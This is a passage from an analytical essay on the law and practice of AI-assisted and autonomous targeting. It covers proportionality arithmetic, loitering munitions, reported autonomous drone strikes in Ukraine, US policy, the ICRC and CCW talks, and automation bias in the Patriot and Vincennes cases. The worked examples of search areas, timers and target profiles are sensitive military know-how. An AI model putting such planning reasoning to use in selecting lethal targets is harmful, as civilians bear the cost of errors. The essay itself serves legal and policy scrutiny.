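| It hits the intended object | 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| It hits a civilian vehicle | 4% | 3 | 0.12 |
| It does not fire | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.30 |

The standard estimate covers only the 0.2 in the first row, because analysts assume the target is correct and the weapon works. Hitting the wrong vehicle accounts for 4% of the outcomes but 40% of the expected deaths. Here the failure to fire kills nobody, but other malfunctions could add deaths.

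If the total of 0.30 is too high, a commander needs the separate rows to judge how to lower it. A smaller warhead would reduce the 0.18 but might leave the 0.12 almost unchanged, because the weapon would still hit the civilian vehicle directly.

### Whether misidentification counts towards proportionality

Lawyers could consider the 0.12 under the rule of proportionality, or deal with it only under the rules of distinction and precautions.

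The case for including the risk of misidentification in proportionality starts from the treaty's wording, which covers civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". A commander who knows the weapon's error rate can expect it to hit about four civilian vehicles in every 100 uses. The resulting civilian deaths are as foreseeable as those near the intended target. The rules on doubt also fit such errors poorly when the weapon is autonomous, because nobody looks at the particular vehicle before the weapon strikes it.

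Leaving the 0.12 out can also make the more harmful weapon look safer. Suppose a second weapon has a 95% chance of hitting the intended object, with 0.25 deaths expected if it does, a 1% chance of hitting the same civilian vehicle and a 4% chance of not firing. The first weapon looks safer if planners count only deaths around the intended object, with 0.18 expected against about 0.24 for the second, but adding the deaths expected from hitting the vehicle brings the totals to 0.30 for the first and about 0.27 for the second.

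The opposing argument relies on another word in the treaty, "incidental". When the weapon mistakes a car for its target, it attacks the people inside, so their deaths are not incidental to an attack on something else. If their deaths go into the proportionality calculation, a large enough military advantage could excuse bad identification. Suppose the target is a launcher about to fire on a city, and the weapon is as likely to hit the civilian car as the launcher. The risk of a mistake would add 1.5 expected deaths, which a commander might accept to save the city. The rules on distinction and precautions would instead require the commander to ask whether a 50 percent chance of hitting the right target is enough to justify attacking, and whether anyone could feasibly improve it.

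The choice often doesn't change what the commander must do first. If another sensor pass would cut the chance of hitting the civilian vehicle from 4% to 1%, expected deaths from that mistake would fall from 0.12 to 0.03. The commander should order the pass if it is feasible, even if an expected 0.30 deaths would clearly not be excessive.

The two positions treat the remaining 0.03 differently. If misidentification is considered only under distinction and precautions, nobody has to weigh those deaths once the identification is certain enough and feasible checks are complete. If proportionality includes them, they could decide a close case against the attack. Sari's view that the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake reduces this difference, but it still leaves the deaths out of the final total.

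The best approach is to apply both rules in sequence. Distinction and precautions should set a minimum standard for identification that holds however large the military advantage. If the weapon meets that standard, the commander should add the deaths still expected from misidentification to the incidental harm before judging proportionality. The first step tests whether the weapon is reliable enough to use, and the second counts the harm still likely if the commander uses it, so the same risk is not counted twice.

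### The case that AI protects civilians

The strongest argument for AI starts from human mistakes. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. In a footnote to their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs also attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets, an error that the casualty formula leaves out.

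More careful preparation can prevent such mistakes. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that operators had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Planners studied normal civilian life in an area beforehand. CNA's analysis suggests that these changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness.

Software could process weeks of video and show a crew that people cut grass in that field every morning, a pattern no analyst would have had time to discover. It could also replace the density table for the farmhouse with a count of the people there last night, and trace which clinics depend on a power line. CNA recommends using AI to study patterns of life, estimate collateral damage and anticipate effects on civilian infrastructure.

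On this argument, refusing the technology could harm civilians. CNA suggests that using an autonomous weapon might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57 if it hit the wrong target less often than the alternatives. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey are much more critical of AI targeting, but they also argue that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions feasible. An armed force that could easily find out who was in the farmhouse would then have less excuse for relying on a table.

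All of this depends on the systems causing less harm. The improvement in Afghanistan came from changes in policy and planning, so it supports the aim of reducing harm but isn't evidence for any particular software. CNA compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, citing a study in which the cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones although they followed the rules of the road and were never at fault. CNA rightly concludes that people should judge autonomous weapons by how much inadvertent harm they cause as well as by whether they follow the rules.

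### The Civilian Protection Center and its software

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm led to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises US forces on preventing and investigating such harm and could have helped run this test. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The department describes this as a cut of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the cut was more than three-quarters.

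The center nevertheless developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, which adds data about civilians to the shared map that commanders use, to support targeting and planning. Staff built it after noticing that military exercises lacked realistic civilians. Planners are less likely to overlook a school if it appears on the map they already have open.

The center also built a prototype AI assistant for analysing civilian data and worked with a company to connect it to Maven. The department says that during an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, this pilot cut by 97% the time civil affairs staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment. Three Army corps asked for improved versions.

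The 97% figure measures the time saved in checking information about civilians in one exercise, not how quickly or accurately anyone validated targets. The department gives neither the original time nor an error rate, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim. Civilians could still benefit if staff used the saved time to check buildings they would otherwise have skipped, but might gain nothing if staff used it to approve more attacks.

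The cuts make it harder to learn which of these happens. To recalibrate an estimate, a force must compare the casualties it predicted with those it later found. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that, as of February 2025, a platform for managing civilian harm data was on track to start operating that October. The department then stopped the project. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, but The Intercept (2026) reports that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send it to the center instead.

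### Civilian deaths in Iran

US forces used AI targeting tools on a large scale in the Iran war. The available counts show heavy civilian harm but do not show how much of it AI caused or prevented, so they do not supply the missing evidence in favor of AI targeting.

*Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), by Airwars and two other groups, reports that US and Israeli forces killed at least 1,443 civilians, including 217 children, between 28 February and 23 March. That count comes from one of the partner groups, Human Rights Activists in Iran. Airwars itself identified at least 130 incidents. According to Shoker and Dorsey, a later Airwars overview documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the first 40 days of the war.

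*Day 39 of U.S. and Israeli Attacks on Iran* (2026), from HRANA, the news agency of Human Rights Activists in Iran, gives 1,701 civilian deaths, 1,221 military deaths and 714 that HRANA could not classify. The civilian figure is so close to Airwars' that the two may not be independent. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) gives a much lower civilian count and a much higher total. Civilians make up 13.5% of the deaths in Hengaw's count but about 47% in HRANA's, so the ratio of civilian to military deaths is uncertain.

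Better counts would not let researchers compare similar attacks with and without AI unless they also had records of which strikes used it. In March, a US military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). The deaths in Iran do not support the claim that AI made targeting safer, though they also do not prove that it made targeting worse.

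A fair comparison would also separate harm per strike from harm over a whole campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that with Maven's help, US forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day in Iran as was possible before. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but a force carried out ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die, unless the extra strikes shortened the war.

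## Activating a weapon that chooses its target later

Collateral damage estimation starts from a known target, such as a launcher beside a particular farmhouse. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon may not know the target yet. The commander and the operator therefore have to judge the settings that determine what the weapon will treat as a target, where and for how long it will search, and how many times it may strike. They also have to forecast what might change after launch, because they may be unable to intervene later.

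### What the settings control

The weapon might attack harmless objects that match its target profile, such as a load of pipe with the outline of a rocket launcher. The operator therefore needs to know what the sensor measures, because a label such as "rocket launcher" only names what the designers wanted the weapon to find.

The size of the search area and the length of the search determine how many harmless objects the weapon examines. Suppose it wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000. If 50 civilian vehicles are in the area at launch and another 20 arrive each hour, the weapon examines 80 in ninety minutes, and the chance of at least one wrong match is about 8%. Cutting the search to twenty minutes lowers the number examined to about 57 and the chance to about 5.5%. Halving the area, and with it the vehicles and arrivals, lowers the chance to about 4% over the full ninety minutes.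 A smaller area helps more here because most of the vehicles are there from the start, but a shorter search would help more on a busy road with few parked vehicles.

This calculation treats errors as independent. But if the profile matches one farm lorry of a certain model, it will probably match every lorry of that model, so the operator also needs to know what people drive in the area.

A cap on the number of strikes limits repeated mistakes but doesn't make the first one less likely. A munition that explodes on its first match can make only one mistake, while a drone with six missiles could make the same mistake six times before anyone saw the results.

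These limits work only if the weapon stays within them. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the weapon may drift out of its area while its estimated position is still inside. The situation can also change even if the weapon works perfectly. Friendly troops may advance into the area, residents may return to a village, or enemy soldiers may surrender.

### The same munition over open sea and over a town

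Some munitions search for radar signals and dive at the source. Israel's Harpy, sold since the 1990s, is one. Suppose a commander activates such a munition for thirty minutes over a 20 km by 20 km square of open sea to attack the air-defence radar on an enemy frigate. Signals specialists have established that merchant ships' navigation radars use different frequencies and pulse patterns.

A patrol aircraft has just searched the square and a margin of 14 km around it, and found no civilian or neutral ships. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 14 km in half an hour, so no ship at that speed can reach the square from outside the margin before the munition expires. For a ninety-minute search, the aircraft would have to clear a margin of about 42 km.

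Now suppose the commander activates the same munition over a town for thirty minutes, because the enemy has put the same type of radar on a lorry. The munition may recognise the signal just as reliably. But if the lorry stops beside a clinic and switches on its radar, the munition would still attack, because its target profile describes only the signal.

| What the commander needs to know | Open sea | Town |
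|---|---|---|
| What else could send a matching signal | Nothing that the patrol or the signals specialists found | Possibly a decoy transmitter on a roof |
| Who is near the real radar | The frigate's crew | Whoever lives or works where the lorry stops |
| What could change in thirty minutes | The frigate may move, but no merchant ship can arrive | The lorry may park by the clinic, or a bus may pull up beside it |
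| How long a survey stays useful | As long as the margin is wide enough | A few minutes at most |

The operator can have the same well-founded trust in the munition's ability to recognise the radar over the sea and over the town. But she has good reason to trust it with the attack only over the sea, where she knows roughly what it could hit and who would be nearby.

Different facts could reverse these conclusions. Countries export naval radars, so a neutral frigate might carry the same model, and a commander could not trust the munition near it. In the town, the radar might stand in the middle of a large walled barracks, and the commander might confine the munition to a 300-metre circle inside the walls. The commander would then have nearly chosen the target in advance.

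### Whether a class of objects is specific enough

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, including those "not directed at a specific military objective". A commander who activates the anti-radar munition has chosen a class of objects and a place, and it is disputed whether this is specific enough.

On a strict reading, an objective is specific only if someone has identified it. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which seems to imply that they know which objects these are. Whether something is a military objective also depends on the circumstances at the time, which can differ between objects of the same type. For example, one frigate may be hunting a convoy while another in its class has surrendered.

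On a looser reading, the rule forbids firing blindly, and launching a munition that strikes only military radars is not firing blindly. Navies have long used homing torpedoes and sea mines that react to a passing ship nobody has individually chosen. The strict reading would also make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a consequence Sari objects to in the ICRC's position on legal assessments. Most states don't want that consequence, but their opposition does not prove the strict reading wrong.

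The looser reading needs a limit, because otherwise a commander could activate a weapon with a target profile as broad as "vehicles". A sensible test is how strongly a match with the profile indicates that an object is a military objective. An air-defence radar on a warship is military by nature, so a match is strong evidence. A lorry usually becomes a military objective only through its use, which its outline does not reveal. In its 2021 position, the ICRC similarly suggested that states limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

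Even when a target matches a military radar, destroying it may not offer a definite military advantage at that moment. The commander has to predict whether it will, and that prediction is more reliable over thirty minutes than over a week.

Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one attack when a commander activates several munitions together. If six munitions form a single attack, the value of five strikes on warships might seem to outweigh the harm from a sixth on a radar beside a clinic. Judging each strike separately as well would keep the value of the other five from obscuring that harm.

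### Cancelling an attack after losing the link

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. When an enemy jams the link to a weapon, the people who launched it may learn nothing more about the target or the civilians nearby. On a literal reading, the duty would then never arise. That reading would reward a force for cutting itself off from information that could require it to stop an attack, and it fits poorly with the separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

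An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it may be in the air for only a minute. If a munition searches for ninety minutes, a bus has far more time to enter the search area, so the comparison is fair only for short flights.

Before launch, a force can prepare for some of the reasons it might later need to cancel an attack. It can set the weapon to break off when its timer runs out, when it can no longer determine its position reliably, or when its sensors detect something that should not be there. It could also set the weapon to break off whenever the link fails. That would prevent attacks that nobody could cancel, but an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming the link.

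A commander who lets the weapon continue without a link should be able to name the developments that would require cancellation and explain why they are unlikely to happen before the timer runs out. Over the sea, the main worry is a civilian ship, and the cleared margin removes most of that risk. Over the town, anyone who walks round a corner could be a reason to cancel, and much of that risk would remain even with a five-minute timer.

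### The military case under jamming

Commanders have a serious reason to accept some of these risks. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, citing Ars Technica, reports that Russian jamming increasingly forces drones in Ukraine to navigate, find routes and recognise objects by themselves. Another Ukrainian site, Glavcom, repeats a Bloomberg report that jam-resistant drones with autonomous guidance let Ukraine hit command posts and depots up to 150 km behind the front.

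Removing the link also means that defenders can't jam it or take it over. Dev.ua reports that a group of Russian drones over the city of Zaporizhzhia emitted no radio signals and carried no communication antennas.

Autonomy can also protect a force's own people. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. It also presents the argument that weapons able to recognise a target could be safer than unguided bombs and shells, which hit whatever is beneath them. A force without such a weapon might shell a whole grove to destroy one launcher.

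Much of this case supports a more limited technology that guides a drone onto a target without letting it choose one. In many earlier Russian and Ukrainian drones, a remote pilot selects the target and AI takes over only for the final approach. If jamming cuts the link in the last minute, the drone can still hit the lorry that the pilot chose. In September 2026 Glavnoe reported that six of seven manufacturers had passed a Ukrainian defence ministry trial of modules that guide a drone onto a moving ground target.

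Over shorter distances, pilots can also use fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. The case for letting the weapon choose is strongest when nobody can select a target before the link fails. A mobile launcher 100 km behind the front may have moved several times since the last satellite image, and a weapon that can only fly to the old position would then miss it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

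On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. RBC-Ukraine initially reported two deaths and nine injuries.

Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once the drone was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

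The investigators found that drones from this attack and others in the city had no antennas and carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone would not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have followed a preset route. Stronger evidence comes from the computer's unencrypted memory, which officials said held terrain images for navigation and code that revealed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

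Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the module was its product, but this does not establish what the software did. The account of the targeting depends mainly on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The people who launched the drone knew which petrol station it was heading for and presumably what it would look for there. They could expect people to be around a petrol station in a city, but they could not know who would be there when the drone arrived. With no link to the drone, they could not see Bubynets running away or call off the attack.

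They may also have known little about how the drone would fly among real buildings. It failed to get around a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that its makers had trained it in virtual reality.

The drone never reached the tanks, so the deaths are not evidence that its software misidentified a target. Better recognition would not have made the attack lawful. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can become a military objective if, for example, it fuels army vehicles and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, and it is unclear why. If the station had no military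 use, the gravest fault lay in the destination and target profile that people chose.

The case also shows that it can be unclear whether to label a weapon fully autonomous or semi-autonomous. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the first label, which could suggest that people had no part in choosing the target. But if the operators intended the drone to attack only the tanks at that station, they had arguably selected a specific target group, which might make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive.

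### The test near Bakhmut

A reported Ukrainian test gave the weapon much more freedom. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone manufacturer Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at a press event in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and dates it to around mid-2024.

According to Glavcom's summary of the interview, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. After about ten minutes they switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever their recognition software found. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found a few dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

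The evidence does not justify the confidence of Kokhanovskyi's statement that the team knew everything the drones found there would be destroyed. 24 Kanal notes that nobody has released video of the attack, and that the conclusion about who or what killed the soldiers comes from looking at the scene afterwards. The result also leaves out how many of the ten drones found nothing, crashed, or attacked something harmless, so an operator could not work out an error rate from it. InternetUA, relaying Ars Technica, adds that it is unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

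The people who launched the drones knew the boundaries of the search area and had set the weapon to attack anything it recognised there. Their trust therefore depended on knowing that nobody inside was a civilian, a Ukrainian soldier, or a Russian who was wounded or surrendering. The public accounts do not explain how they established this. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, most people may well be combatants, but a system that recognises people would still need a way to detect when a soldier has surrendered.

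Kokhanovskyi said Ukraine had not used the technology widely because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Participants at the press event said government policy requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment was not involved in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control. Kokhanovskyi also said officials were discussing looser restrictions with manufacturers, so the ban may not last.

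### What US policy requires before use

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 turns some of the judgements about area and duration into design requirements. Under the 2023 version, a system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

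The armed services must certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities and in using it with appropriate human judgment. The display must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and some non-lethal systems, but only if they target objects. Lethal autonomous weapons intended to target people therefore need senior approval, but the directive doesn't ban them.

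A system needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside its earlier approval. Approval to use the anti-radar munition over open sea might not cover its use over a town.

These requirements may have changed, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

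#### Deveraux's proposal

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but gives too little guidance on their use. The directive requires commanders to use a system in line with its testing and approval, but it does not specify what they must know before activating it in a particular place.

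He wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation and to define human judgment across the whole engagement. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it, so he considers a human to be always in the loop. His framework has four parts:

- Certification: the people who plan for and use the weapons would need specific training and a recognised qualification.
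- Authority: commanders could launch a weapon after a trained and certified staff had completed the planning for a lawful attack. Deveraux warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.
- Restrictions: policy would set some general limits on targets and situations, and a checklist would make planners add limits for each mission.
- Accountability: forces would report and investigate unintended engagements, possibly using a database like those for aviation accidents, and share the lessons with developers and trainers.

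The emphasis on planning is sound, since studying an area carefully beforehand can be more useful than a hurried approval at the end. Deveraux's warning about senior officers is also sensible, because their sign-off on old records was a weak check at Minab.

But saying that a human is always in the loop overstates human control. People designed the drones in the Bakhmut test, chose the area and pressed the button, so they would count as in the loop even if they had no idea who was inside the area. Judgement during planning can replace judgement at the time of the strike only if the planners can foresee what the weapon will encounter. Deveraux's checklist would be much stronger if it required commanders to record what they expected the weapon to find, how they knew, and when that information would be too old to use.

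He supports his proposal with historical precedents from three kinds of mission: hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying terrain to an enemy. Missile defence offers the best support, because people can describe its targets narrowly and have very little time to respond. Mines are a worrying precedent because they have killed civilians long after the fighting ended, which led most states to ban anti-personnel mines.

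### The ICRC's proposed bans

The ICRC wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One proposed ban covers unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC's 2021 position describes as those designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained. Because the definition includes how a weapon is used, the ban could apply to the anti-radar munition over a town but not to the same munition over open sea. States would still have to agree on how much understanding is sufficient.

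The other ban would cover weapons that directly target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated both proposals after the Review Conference in November. In December, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), again called for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

A practical argument for this ban is that a person's legal status can change in seconds. A profile for "person with a rifle" might match a fighter, a farmer guarding sheep, or a soldier surrendering with his rifle held over his head. A warship can surrender too, but its radar distinguishes it from a merchant ship.

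Opponents could answer that a weapon confined to a stretch of front without civilians might harm fewer protected people than a barrage of shells. A ban on weapons that target people would also allow a weapon that targets tanks, even though it kills the crews. These objections somewhat weaken the practical argument, because better sensors could reduce mistakes. They do not rebut the ethical claim in the title of the ICRC's post, which is that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

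A ban on anti-personnel systems would cover the weapon in the Bakhmut test but might not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose intended target was probably a propane tank. Rules on the types of object a weapon may attack would be more relevant to the drone.

### The UN text and the Review Conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2023 the treaty's group of governmental experts, which works by consensus, agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

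In September 2026 the group agreed on a further text. One criticism is that negotiators weakened its wording on human review. How much this matters depends on what people would have had to review. A duty to approve each target before a strike would effectively ban autonomous weapons, so dropping it would mean choosing to regulate them instead. A duty to review the target profile, area and duration before activation would still allow their use, but weakening it would weaken the main check that remains when the operator cannot intervene later.

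The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on the morning of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

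The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before.

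Some coverage was much gloomier. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Both descriptions fit the result, because states agreed to write a text but not to make it law. The new mandate still requires consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 parties could block the final text.

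States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would then not need the agreement of the United States, Russia or Israel. But none of the three has joined either ban, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind their commanders.

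## Accidents and experiments on trusting too much or too little

A rule that leaves people in charge of a weapon works only if they judge the machine well, and they may trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its output or by missing what it misses. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output of a machine that is more reliable than the alternative.

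### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if the software flags a lorry as a rocket launcher and she passes the flag on, although the image shows a load of pipe. Missing a launcher in plain view because the software flagged nothing is an error of omission. The Central Command personnel who took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance before the Minab strike seem to have made an error of omission.

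A single mistake doesn't prove bias. An analyst who sensibly relies on software that is right 95% of the time will still accept some of its errors. To call her biased, one has to show that she relied on it more than she should have, given what she knew or could have checked.

Errors can be harder to catch in a more accurate system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review of experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely, although the variation itself may have helped keep people alert.

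If an analyst reviews forty proposals an hour and one in ten is wrong, she sees four errors an hour and learns what they look like. If only one in 100 is wrong, she sees one every two and a half hours, and nearly all her checks confirm what the screen showed. She therefore gets less practice at spotting errors and has less reason to expect one.

With invented numbers, the effect on 1,000 proposals might be:

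| System | Wrong proposals | Share the analyst catches | Wrong proposals she passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| More accurate | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| More accurate, after conditions change | 50 | 20% | 40 |

In normal conditions, the better system still leads to fewer mistakes, even though the analyst now catches a much smaller share of its errors. When conditions change, the better system makes half as many errors as the less accurate one, but twice as many get past her.

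### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

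*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment. This equipment sends a radio challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed and that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

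The missing reply was weaker evidence for the software's label than it seemed, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends a reply. To tell the two apart, the crew needed another source of information, such as a headquarters that knew where British aircraft were flying.

Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational practice of using automated settings by default. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of the war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With that many friendly flights,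 even a low rate of false alarms could endanger crews.

It would therefore be unfair to attribute the accidents solely to the operators' automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standing procedures call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior military organisations.

People can also die when crews trust a defensive system too little. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew has set its air-defence system to require permission before firing. Supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the crew sounds the alarm. Montgomery argues that officials who insist on human judgement wrongly assume that there will be time for it and that it will be better than the machine's. A fictional case can't show how often this would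 happen, but it illustrates why an air-defence force might teach its crews to trust the software. Patriot crews needed that training for missile attacks, but they also needed a different rule for when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Writers have since drawn opposite lessons from the case about trust in machines.

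People first suspected the equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the ship's main radar had broken down in June and been repaired by sailors, and that the captain said he had relied on information from the system. After findings from the inquiry leaked, Time's *blaming men not machines* blamed sailors who had misread good data. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output, which would make the case an example of algorithm aversion.

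The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support the version in which the crew rejected the machine's identification of the aircraft. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. But he added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to do that, so Aegis gave the crew no identification to reject.

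#### How the crew came to see a fighter

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the Vincennes while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis detected the civilian code from the airliner's transponder, but a sailor who queried the aircraft also received a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

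The sailor had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up another aircraft's signal. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history command, thinks the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. The sailor reported the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

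The officer in charge of air defence had someone check the published schedule for the flight and was told there was no such flight. Cox attributes this mistake partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The civilian code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian either, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both military and civilian codes.

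A more damaging confusion followed when the computer changed the Vincennes's track number for the airliner from 4474 to 4131, the number another American ship was using for the same aircraft. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. According to Cox, this was true of the navy jet, while the cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

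The inquiry was less certain about this. Crowe wrote that the altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, and that investigators could not satisfactorily explain why a petty officer then reported a descent. Three other people in the room also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when the airliner was about nine miles away and at more than 13,000 feet.

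#### Whom and what they trusted

The crew had accurate data on the airliner's height and its civilian code, but they also had a military code from the wrong aircraft and a track number that now referred to a different aircraft. They acted on the wrong information without noticing the conflict. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large display whether a contact was climbing or descending, and redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions.

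The clearest case of excessive trust may have been on another ship, the frigate USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing steadily and detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from an F-14. When he pointed his missile radar at it, it did not react, though a fighter probably would have. He concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced system, had better information than he did, so he did not pass on his assessment, and the Vincennes lost an independent check.

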